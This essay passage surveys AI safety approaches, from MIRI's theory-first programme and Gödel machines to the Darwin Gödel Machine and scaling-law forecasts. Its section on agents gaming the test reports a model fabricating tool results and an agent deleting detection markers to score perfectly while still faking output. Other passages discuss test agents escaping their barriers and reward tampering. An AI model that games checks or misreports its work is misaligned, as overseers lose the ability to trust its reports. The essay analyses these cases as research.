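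The argument has some force, but a faster start also brings the dangerous systems closer, and nothing ensures that the theorists use the extra time well. Goertzel and Pitt judged in 2012 that practical work was in no danger of getting ahead of the theory. Eleven or twelve years later, some of the institute's staff, who had been more worried than most, found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected.

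### Design, code and checking together

The LessWrong user rwallace drew on ordinary software engineering to argue for feedback in *Design, Implement and Verify* (2022). He started from Rice's theorem, by which no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves in some particular way, unless all programs do or none does. So no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI is Friendly. He argued that programmers still write reliable software because they develop a program together with their understanding of why it works, rather than starting from an arbitrary program. Preferably, they also check some of its properties mechanically.

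He concluded that training a huge opaque system and examining it afterwards would fail, and so would working out safety purely in theory. The second approach, he wrote, would be like expecting Babbage and his collaborator Ada Lovelace to deduce Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in modern processors, disclosed in 2018, that let a program read data it isn't authorized to read. He also thought general AI was much harder to build than Yudkowsky did and that it posed no threat to human existence, so he saw less danger in trying to build it.

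His critics had several good answers:

- Rice's theorem applies just as well to the property of adding two numbers, and nobody finds it impossible to write a calculator. A checker that sometimes answers "I don't know" can still be useful, and any program that fits in the universe is finite anyway.
- People understood Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor long before there were computers. The Singularity Institute's successor had itself designed a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, called logical induction, and had proved interesting things about it, though the algorithm was too slow to run.
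- Problems that people can solve by thought alone aren't necessarily easy. Fermat's Last Theorem took mathematicians more than 350 years.
- Engineers designed the chips and other people found the flaws. One critic thought those people could have found them from the designs alone, without any silicon, if someone had been willing to pay for such an odd exercise.

The first answer removes the theorem from the argument, which depends little on it. The others show that thought alone can solve small, exactly defined problems, as it did with Lenski's EQU program. When given a similar example, Rwallace replied that the important words were "small" and "simple".

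Another critic compared two strategies using invented numbers. The first has a 1 per cent chance of working and can't kill anyone along the way. The second has a 10 per cent chance of working if its builders get to finish it, but a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone before they do. Its overall chance of success is therefore 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, which is half that of the first. Rwallace didn't dispute the arithmetic, but he said the first strategy's chance was zero for all practical purposes if it meant designing everything before implementing anything. Neither could cite a case that would settle whether pure theory has any chance of working.

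The critic and Rwallace then found that they agreed more than they had thought. The critic suggested that nobody could expect to survive building lots of general AIs while working out how to make them safe, but also that nobody could work it out without writing a great deal of closely related code. Rwallace accepted this and said he had never meant a full superhuman AGI to be one of the steps. That leaves a gap at the end of his method, which Yudkowsky's rule shares. However many weaker systems the builders design, run and check together, they eventually have to switch on the first one that could be dangerous, based on what they learned from systems that weren't.

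### When running a system teaches the wrong lesson

Designers who run weaker systems still have to notice what is wrong with them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth asked when iterative development fails. He reasoned that if it is enough to make AI safe, people will probably do it and survive, so safety research should concentrate on the cases where it isn't enough. Two were already well known. AI might become dangerous so suddenly that the first dangerous version has to be right, or an AI might behave well during tests to deceive the testers. Wentworth thought several duller failures were more robust.

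The problem may be hidden. Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers soon write code that fails silently, so customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive can no longer see it. Wentworth thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. In this method, people rate a system's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely, so it also rewards faults the raters overlook. In one experiment, a system learning to grasp a ball learned instead to hold its simulated hand in front of the ball, which looked like grasping to the human judges.

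The designers may not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, and finds that it works as promised. Nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing it as a generator would not reveal this. Asking a second AI for advice may not help, because the designers may be unable to tell whether the advice is true. Similarly, a medieval lord who watched an enemy make gunpowder would have had no easy way to tell a true warning about an explosion from a false story about a magic ritual.

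Trial and error sometimes gives feedback too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have taken decades to reveal what the lead did to people. What people can measure also sometimes differs from what they want. Trial and error can show which arguments persuade a man to vote for a candidate, but not whether voting for her would help create the kind of society he wants.

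The earlier cases mostly avoided these failures. Babbage designed his engine to jam when a wheel was out of place, and Knuth could see a badly set formula on the page. The coding agents came closer to failing this way, since many of their wrong repairs passed the tests the agents had chosen.

One commenter objected that Wentworth treated iteration as either working or failing, when it might work to some degree, and better methods of human feedback could make it work well enough for survival. Wentworth replied that even where iteration works, the extra research adds nothing, because companies fix the problems their customers and engineers can see, with no help from safety researchers. He also said he was nearly certain that iteration would fail for general AI. The commenter found this confidence odd, because Wentworth had taken his main argument, about measurement, from Paul Christiano, another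 safety researcher, who considered the problem far less serious. The objection seems right. Wentworth's examples show that iteration can fail in several ordinary ways, but they give no reason to think it nearly always will. They don't help the theory-first plan much either, because a theorist who doesn't think to ask about bombs will leave them out of the theory.

### What became of the programme

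The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For the next few years it worked mainly on the mathematical theory of idealised reasoners, and in 2017 it turned to a programme that involved more engineering. Nearly all current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a model little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting models are hard for people to interpret. MIRI hoped to find different, practical foundations for AI that would produce systems people could understand.

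MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes its executive director, Nate Soares, as writing that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject, or the theory behind the project. The project had also moved too slowly, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. Some researchers left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI had kept most of the work private, so outsiders can't easily judge which of the three explanations is correct.

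Soares was writing about the 2017 project, not the plan Fox and Sotala had described, but MIRI soon lost confidence in technical research more generally. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it was very unlikely that anyone would learn to make smarter-than-human AI safe quickly enough, and gave priority to policy and public communication. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards such AI until researchers understood far more. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and thought people should first find ways to increase human intelligence, then leave the theory to the smarter people who resulted. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that its own research and the whole field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

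This is still Yudkowsky's rule that nobody should build what they can't make safe, now applied to everyone. Fox and Sotala's warning about competitors also looks sound in hindsight, because the systems that changed MIRI's outlook came from companies that trained large models by gradient descent without waiting for a theory.

MIRI's failure is weaker evidence about whether a theory is possible. A commenter on the January update estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever tried to find original approaches, and that many of them shared philosophical assumptions. The commenter added that conceptual progress often comes suddenly, as it did for Newton and Einstein. That is fair, but Newton and Einstein were explaining a world that other people had already measured. A theory of general AI would have to describe systems that nobody has observed, and the people developing it can't tell whether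 they are one year or fifty years from finishing.

### When the test itself can do harm

Yudkowsky's rule allows any harmless test, but builders can be wrong about which tests are harmless. For example, to find out how well an unreleased AI agent can break into computers, a company has to let it try, so the test's safety depends on the barriers around the agent. If the agent gets past them, it may attack the computers of people who never agreed to take part, even though the company hasn't released it.

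A break-in like this would confirm Yudkowsky's worry that a system can harm outsiders while its builders are only testing it. It would be far less serious than the catastrophe he feared, since human criminals break into computers every day. It also wouldn't require a self-improving AI, so it wouldn't be evidence for his calculation.

Running the system would also show the builders which barrier around a particular test fails, which they could hardly have learned from theory. Someone who knows about the simulated hand in front of the ball can predict that an AI may satisfy its testers without doing what they wanted, but not which barrier will fail. Other people would bear some of the harm from finding out this way.

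Testers could lower the risk by giving the agent only simulated computers to attack. No real company would be harmed, and the testers could still count how often the agent went beyond its assignment. This is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he said that builders could usually find another way to test an idea. The test is harmless, though, only as long as the system can't escape the simulation.

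## The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine: self-improvement by proof and by trial

Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that would change its own program only after showing that the change was harmless. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already published a similar design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formula can refer to itself. A Gödel machine replaces all or part of its program once it finds a proof that the replacement will serve its goal better. It doesn't have to run the replacement first, so a working Gödel machine could make design leaps on its own. Nobody has built a practical one. In 2025, researchers borrowed the name for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that also rewrites itself but tests every new version instead of proving anything about it.

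### How a Gödel machine would rewrite itself

The machine's first program has two parts. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms (statements accepted without proof) that describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
- the machine's own first program;
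- whatever the designers know about the environment, including probabilities;
- the goal, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

A program that contains its own description sounds circular, but programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own text.

The searcher tries out small programs, each of which proposes a replacement and attempts to build a proof about it. They can extend a proof only with an axiom or a valid step of inference, so a mistaken step can't get in. The machine is looking for one kind of theorem:

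expected reward if it switches to the replacement now > expected reward if it carries on with the present program

When the Gödel machine finds such a proof, it switches to the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the goal. But the machine can adopt a new goal only if it can prove that doing so is better by the standard of the old one.

Schmidhuber had a good reason to prefer proofs to tests. A machine with a single life can't follow one policy to the end, then go back and try another, but it can use a proof to compare the two beforehand. In one of his examples, it is 8:00 in the evening, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. An agent can work out that it should leave now without first going hungry for a night or planning every detail of the route.

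He also proved that each rewrite is globally optimal, in a particular sense. Keeping the present program includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side of the inequality already counts any better replacement the machine might find later. As long as its axioms are consistent, the machine can't prove the inequality when waiting for a better replacement would be worthwhile. It therefore never accepts a small gain that would make it miss a larger one. But the replacement need not be the best possible program, or even a good one. If the search would find nothing else for a century, almost any improvement is optimal in this sense.

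Even this design uses some execution feedback. One instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents to the proof as a fact. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. The machine might also prove that some experiment in the outside world is worth doing. Its first program has to run well enough to keep the machine going until it finds its first proof.

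### Why nobody has built a practical one

The search would take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions and the shortest program that finds a useful proof has 30 of them, that program gets one part in 10^30 of the time. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, it would advance by one step about every 30 trillion years. Schmidhuber expected the machine to speed up its own search, and suggested that designers could supply useful theorems at the start, though he left open which ones. But the machine would still have to find the first speed-up using the slow search.

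Useful changes are also rarely provable. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worthwhile. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a more typical example, whether an AI that writes code would benefit from a new tool for running tests. A tool that helps one agent may confuse another. The answer depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive it.

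Schmidhuber accepted that the Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and said that people couldn't do much in such cases either. His claim about people seems wrong, since they often adopt unproved improvements after trying them and finding that they work.

Finally, a proof is only as reliable as the description it starts from. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory are both 1, and only inputs from outside can change those bits. The machine's proofs would then be about the two bits, whatever the designers wanted them to stand for. If the machine found a way to make the environment send it ones, it could prove that doing so would raise its reward. The description of the hardware can be wrong too, since real chips sometimes make errors. Schmidhuber proposed using theorems that hold only with a certain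 probability, but then each change would again carry the small risk that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

An AI that relies on proofs faces another problem when it builds a successor. Suppose it acts only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is now deciding whether to build a cleverer AI that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument: the successor will do only what T proves to be safe, and whatever T proves is true, so the successor's actions will be safe.

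T can't supply the second step of that argument. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T already proves S. So T can prove that its proofs of a statement are trustworthy only if it can also prove the statement. (If S is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's result that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.) The first AI would have to prove each of its successor's actions safe in advance, but a cleverer successor was meant to find actions its builder hadn't thought of. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle, and says that an agent tiles itself when it produces successors of its own kind, which could do the same.

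One way around the obstacle is to give the first AI a further axiom stating that T is reliable. It can then trust a successor that uses plain T, but that successor can't trust another AI like itself. With a stack of 100 such axioms, the line can last for 100 generations, but each generation has a weaker logic than its parent, which is undesirable for self-improvement.

MIRI worked on this problem for several years. Yudkowsky presented it in 2013, and Soares published a walkthrough that December, which is listed in GreaterWrong's *Tiling Agents*. In January 2015 Soares posted about "Vingean reflection", the wider question of how an agent can reason reliably about a cleverer agent. The researchers found partial solutions, some of which replaced proof with probability, but no complete one.

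The Gödel machine seems to run into the same obstacle. Schmidhuber wrote that the proof for one rewrite covers all the later rewrites it leads to. To prove this, the machine would often have to show that its future proofs will be right. Even justifying a faster proof searcher may be harder than he thought, because finding proofs sooner is useful only if what they prove is true.

It is less clear how much this would matter to engineers. Mathematicians trust arithmetic without proving its reliability from within arithmetic. Designers could likewise build a proof checker that the AI may not alter, and accept its axioms on their own judgement. The AI could then improve nearly everything except its basic logic. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to an endless chain of leaps in which each AI must justify the next entirely by itself, but not to a single leap that people have checked.

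### seL4: what proof can do at scale

Engineers have completed a machine-checked proof of a substantial program, though not one that rewrites itself. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of a computer. Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, designed it and proved that its code meets its specification. *seL4*, the group's account of the project, reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, which is code written almost directly in a chip's instructions. The proof has more than 150,000 lines, about 17 for each line of C.

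The team found errors through the proof that it had missed when running the kernel. It counted 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and student projects had turned up 16 before the proof of that code began in earnest. The other 144 were found afterwards. Testing had lasted only two months, and more of it would have found more bugs, but probably not all of them, as TeX's faulty multiplication routine suggests. Slides from NICTA (2009), the institute where the group then worked, also list about 150 errors in the design and another 150 in the specification, the standard against which the team checked its code. The errors in the specification were exposed by trying to prove things about it.

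The seL4 team used working systems along the way. Earlier kernels in the L4 family already worked. The team then spent two person-years on a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. They ran programs on the prototype in a simulator and revised the design in rounds. Because the design then existed, the first C version took only two weeks. Sumner's agents could port Bun quickly for a similar reason. The whole seL4 project took about 25 person-years, including 12 to prove the kernel correct and 10 to develop the proof tools. The team thought it could do the same again in less than 10 person-years.

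The proof assumes that the compiler, the assembler code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine are correct, so it does not cover processor flaws such as Meltdown. The seL4 project therefore still runs tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

The seL4 work concerned a small program with an exact specification. A Gödel machine would have to prove that a new program will earn more reward in the outside world, and nobody has written a specification of that world. Like Cleanroom, which used less rigorous arguments, seL4 supports the idea that proof can replace a lot of debugging, but it gives little reason to think that proof can replace prototypes.

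### The Darwin Gödel Machine: testing every version

Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The system rewrites the program but does not change the model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all the rewriting. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and the editing tool could change a file only by replacing all of it.

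Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. A second language model, o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in one of the two experiments the best agents went on to a further 140.
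5. Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* such children, its weight is

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. An agent that solves a fifth, also childless, has a weight of about 0.05, so the system is about ten times less likely to pick it. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be picked. Like the archive in novelty search, this gives poor performers a chance to lead to better agents.

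After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20 per cent for the starting agent. In a separate experiment, the agents used the model o3-mini to solve Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and the score on the full set rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers also ran weakened versions of the system. The table gives the best scores in per cent; the Polyglot scores come from a sample of 50 tasks.

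| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Keeping an archive of earlier versions made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad change spoiled every later version, and the system barely improved. Always building on the best agent in the archive recovered about two thirds of the gain, and sometimes building on the others supplied the rest. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, much like the harmful steps in Avida.

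The Darwin Gödel Machine still achieved about 60 per cent of its gain when the unimproved starting agent made all the changes to its descendants, so self-improvement in the strict sense mattered less than the system's name suggests. The remaining 40 per cent is some evidence that better coding agents are also better at improving coding agents. But the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for each of the two baselines, one without the archive and one in which the starting agent made every change. The researchers repeated the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, and reported no repeats of either baseline.

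The headline scores are probably also somewhat too high. Choosing the agent with the best score on a set of tasks favours agents that got lucky on those tasks. On Polyglot, the chosen agent's score fell from 38 per cent on the sample to 30.7 per cent on the full set, while the starting agent's score hardly changed. The researchers did not report a full-set score for SWE-bench.

The improvements carried over to some other settings. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of 200 tasks, while the starting agent solved 19 per cent. Without any earlier exposure to Polyglot, the same agent scored 28.9 per cent on it, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved on that benchmark. But with either of the two Claude models, the Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point.

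The Darwin Gödel Machine started from a language model that other people had built and tested, and it mostly rediscovered sensible techniques that human designers already knew. For example, its agents gained an editing tool that could replace a single passage, and they learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The resulting agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results others had reproduced, but not as well as the best commercial agents.

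An appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that only 51.3 per cent of the new agents in the SWE-bench experiment could still do basic code editing. The language model was a competent programmer making one planned change at a time to a fairly short program, yet about half of its changes broke something essential. Running each new version exposed such failures at once. If the model had made ten such changes without running any of them, and each had the same independent chance of success, all ten would have worked about once in 800 attempts. Later models would probably do better, but the figure shows how quickly errors can accumulate when changes aren't tested, even if each change seems reasonable.

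### When the agents gamed the test

A system that replaces proof with testing depends on the quality of its tests. Claude sometimes made up a command and its result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such a false log became part of the text the model worked from, so the agent went on as if its changes had passed. The company calls this hacking the reward function. That seems too strong, because the benchmark's hidden tests decided the score and a false log couldn't make an agent pass them.

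The researchers then tried to make the system fix the fault, which led to a clear case of gaming. They put special markers in the log wherever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant the model was imitating a tool. Agents earned up to 2 points for avoiding this and for using tools properly. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting imaginary results from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes to its ancestors' code. It had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the model still made up results.

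The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and say that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. They caught this case because they could read a record of every change. That worked for a short change to a small program, but it would be much harder if the agents produced changes faster than people could read them, or changes people couldn't understand. This is the hidden problem Wentworth warned about, and a Gödel machine would not avoid it. If the designers had defined its goal as a high score from this detector, it could have proved that removing the markers was an improvement.

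### Later systems

Several later systems give the agents more control over their own improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents couldn't change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and that this brought gains in more than one field. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so it doesn't need a separate period of evolution.

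The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, changes the search to judge an agent by how well its descendants do, because an agent with a good score may not lead to further improvement. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem by the machine's designers that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. But the system can't know how all the possible descendants will turn out, so it has to estimate the value by producing some of them and running them.

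In July 2026 researchers announced the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the agents and the programs that evaluate them evolve together. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) stresses that the work is preliminary and that the team still needs longer searches to find out how far the method can go. Evaluators that improve could close loopholes like the missing markers, but they could also open new ones, since the system would have some influence over how it is evaluated.

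Dream-RSI comes closest to improving something without actually running it. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), it uses records of earlier searches to simulate how a different search method would have performed, then searches with the improved method. The coding agent itself doesn't change. This avoids some real runs, but the simulations need records from earlier ones.

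Zhang and colleagues would eventually like agents to rewrite the code that trains their language models, but they left this for later because training a model takes so much computing power. Testing an agent with a new editing tool on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Trying a new way of training a large model costs much more, so an improver would gain more from being able to predict the result.

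## GPT-4 and later language models: large training runs forecast from small ones

Companies that train large language models also depend on predictions, because they can afford very few runs at full size. A full-size run sometimes uses thousands of times as much computation as their own experiments, but first they train small models by the same method, measure how quickly the error falls as the models grow, and use this to predict how the large one will perform.

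### How a scaling law works

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. To calculate the loss, developers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the results. The loss can't fall to zero, because even a perfect predictor couldn't always guess what a writer will say next.

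A scaling law relates the loss to the resources that went into training. In its simplest form it is

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

where C is the amount of computation and c is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers used. They find a, b and c by fitting the curve to the results of small runs. The term aC^(−b) is the reducible part of the loss.

Suppose b is 0.05 and a small model has a reducible loss of 1.00. If the developers use 10,000 times as much computation, the reducible loss falls to 1.00 × 10,000^(−0.05), or about 0.63. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the small model typically gives the correct token 37 per cent of the probability that a perfect predictor would give it, and the large model gives it 53 per cent. To halve the small model's reducible loss, the developers would need about a million times as much computation.

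Increasing computation by Fox's factor of 1,000 would reduce the loss only from 1.00 to 0.71. A large increase in scale therefore brings a much smaller improvement in performance, at least as measured by the loss. Most of the design also stays the same, because the forecast works only if the large model resembles the small ones.

### What OpenAI forecast in 2023

The best-known forecasts of this kind appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI couldn't tune a model as large as GPT-4 by trial and error, so it developed training methods that behaved predictably at different model sizes. Shortly after the main run began, it forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The forecast was based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, used no partial results from the main run, and was very accurate.

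Few users care about loss, so OpenAI also forecast a score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and fitted a power law to the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that solve a problem. For example, if more computation halves the logarithm of a 1 per cent pass rate, the rate rises to 10 per cent. Halving the logarithm again raises the rate to 32 per cent.

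This method works only on problems that the small models sometimes solve, because a success rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the other forecasts were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

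One of the trends would have misled anyone who extended it. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in the examples the model sees first, every good bet wins and every bad one loses. The model is then asked about a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won, so it answers wrongly if it has learned to judge by the outcome.

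OpenAI recorded its HumanEval forecasts before training finished, which makes them much more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. But it kept GPT-4's size, data and computation secret, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the forecasts. They show that a developer can use small working models to predict some measurements of a model trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation, but not that the developer can list in advance what the large model will be able to do.

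### Abilities are harder to forecast than loss

Later research suggests that OpenAI's success with HumanEval was not typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Details of the set-up could matter a great deal. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, although both used some of the same training data.

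The 39 per cent figure describes one collection of models and tasks, and may not hold for others. Lourie and his co-authors noticed that one task seemed to have no trend only because the models in that study were too similar.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024) traces the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent. If three wrong answers get about 23 per cent each, the model chooses correctly, but if one of them gets 40 per cent, the model chooses that one instead. To forecast the score, a developer has to predict the probability of every option, and the loss on ordinary text is little help in doing so.

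Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) were more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they forecast scores on twelve benchmarks directly from training computation, without first predicting the loss. Their average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. But their largest models used at most 6.7 times as much computation as the ones they fitted the curve to, and they excluded from the fit any results less than five points better than guessing.

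These two results are compatible. Once a model has clearly begun to succeed at a task, developers can often predict how it will do after a modest increase in scale, but an ability that hasn't appeared yet is much harder to predict. More sensitive measurements may let developers predict somewhat further ahead. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses them to forecast accuracy after 1.4 million training steps from the first 80,000, which is about 18 times as much computation.

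Small models may also contain information that doesn't show up in their scores. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), small models did no better than chance on two tasks, yet their predictions correlated strongly with those of large models. Developers could use this correlation to help choose training data, but not to predict the size at which a model will start to get the answers right.

### Using small models to choose a design

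Often a developer only needs to know which of two options will be better at full size. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines "decision accuracy" as how often small models rank a pair of options in the same order as large ones do. Decision accuracy depends considerably on how the developer trains and measures the small models. According to *DataDecide* (2025), the probability that a small model assigns to the correct answer is usually at least as good a guide as the number of questions it gets right.

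The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, also affects how well small runs predict large ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares rankings of training data by small and large models. The correlation between the rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. A developer who saw only the lower correlation could easily have concluded that small models were poor guides, when the fault was in how they were trained.

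Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, similarly found that an accurate scaling law requires trying many settings at each model size. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and varied settings such as the learning rate. They found no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size. They could see one with 64 combinations, but it was accurate only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, as the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

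This much tuning is practical because tiny models take so little computation to train. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, computation grows with the square of the model's size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much computation as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

As a test, Lourie and Cho's team compared two positions for a component that keeps the numbers inside a network within a reasonable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle which position was better. The team's small experiments favoured the position the field had chosen, but the researchers already knew that answer and had to use some judgement to reach it. When they let c differ between the two designs, the curves suggested that the other design would eventually do better, at sizes they hadn't tested.

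Estimates of c vary a lot from sample to sample, and the forecast depends more on c the further a developer extends the curve. The team had good results over one order of magnitude but advised against simply choosing the design with the lowest forecast loss far beyond the data. It also limited its advice to changes in the model. Two models trained on different data may have the same loss but different abilities.

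### Most of the computing budget goes to other work

Developers spend far more on preparing for large training runs than on the runs themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. Epoch's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6 per cent of this, or roughly $500 million, went to final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

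The other 90 per cent therefore did not all go to working intermediate systems, and nobody outside the company can say how much did. Epoch's total depends on reports of investor documents that included projections for the last three months of the year. Epoch also assumed that a reported $1 billion for research was half of a two-year expense. Even if OpenAI had spent only that $1 billion on research, the final runs would have made up only about 12 per cent of the total.

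Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's research computing budget and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's. They had expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since those companies can learn which ideas work from other people's models. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and both estimates are rough. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably make up a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

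Final training runs don't necessarily grow when research computing does. Epoch AI thought that GPT-5 probably used less computation than GPT-4.5 in its final run, but more in total, including experiments. OpenAI's research computing budget was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, provided newer figures when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computation and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Those figures don't separate experiments from final runs, so they can't confirm Epoch's ratio, but a large share of the spending could have gone to experiments.

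### Improvements that small runs understate

A developer who relies on small models may still miss the best ideas, because some improvements help much more at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better methods had reduced the computation needed to train a model to a given loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern techniques from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the techniques they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 10.

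Gundlach's team found a much larger effect when they compared designs at several sizes. Most language models now use the transformer, a 2017 design in which the network can relate any token to any earlier one directly. It replaced the LSTM, which reads a text token by token and carries a summary forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The team extended these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that, at that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

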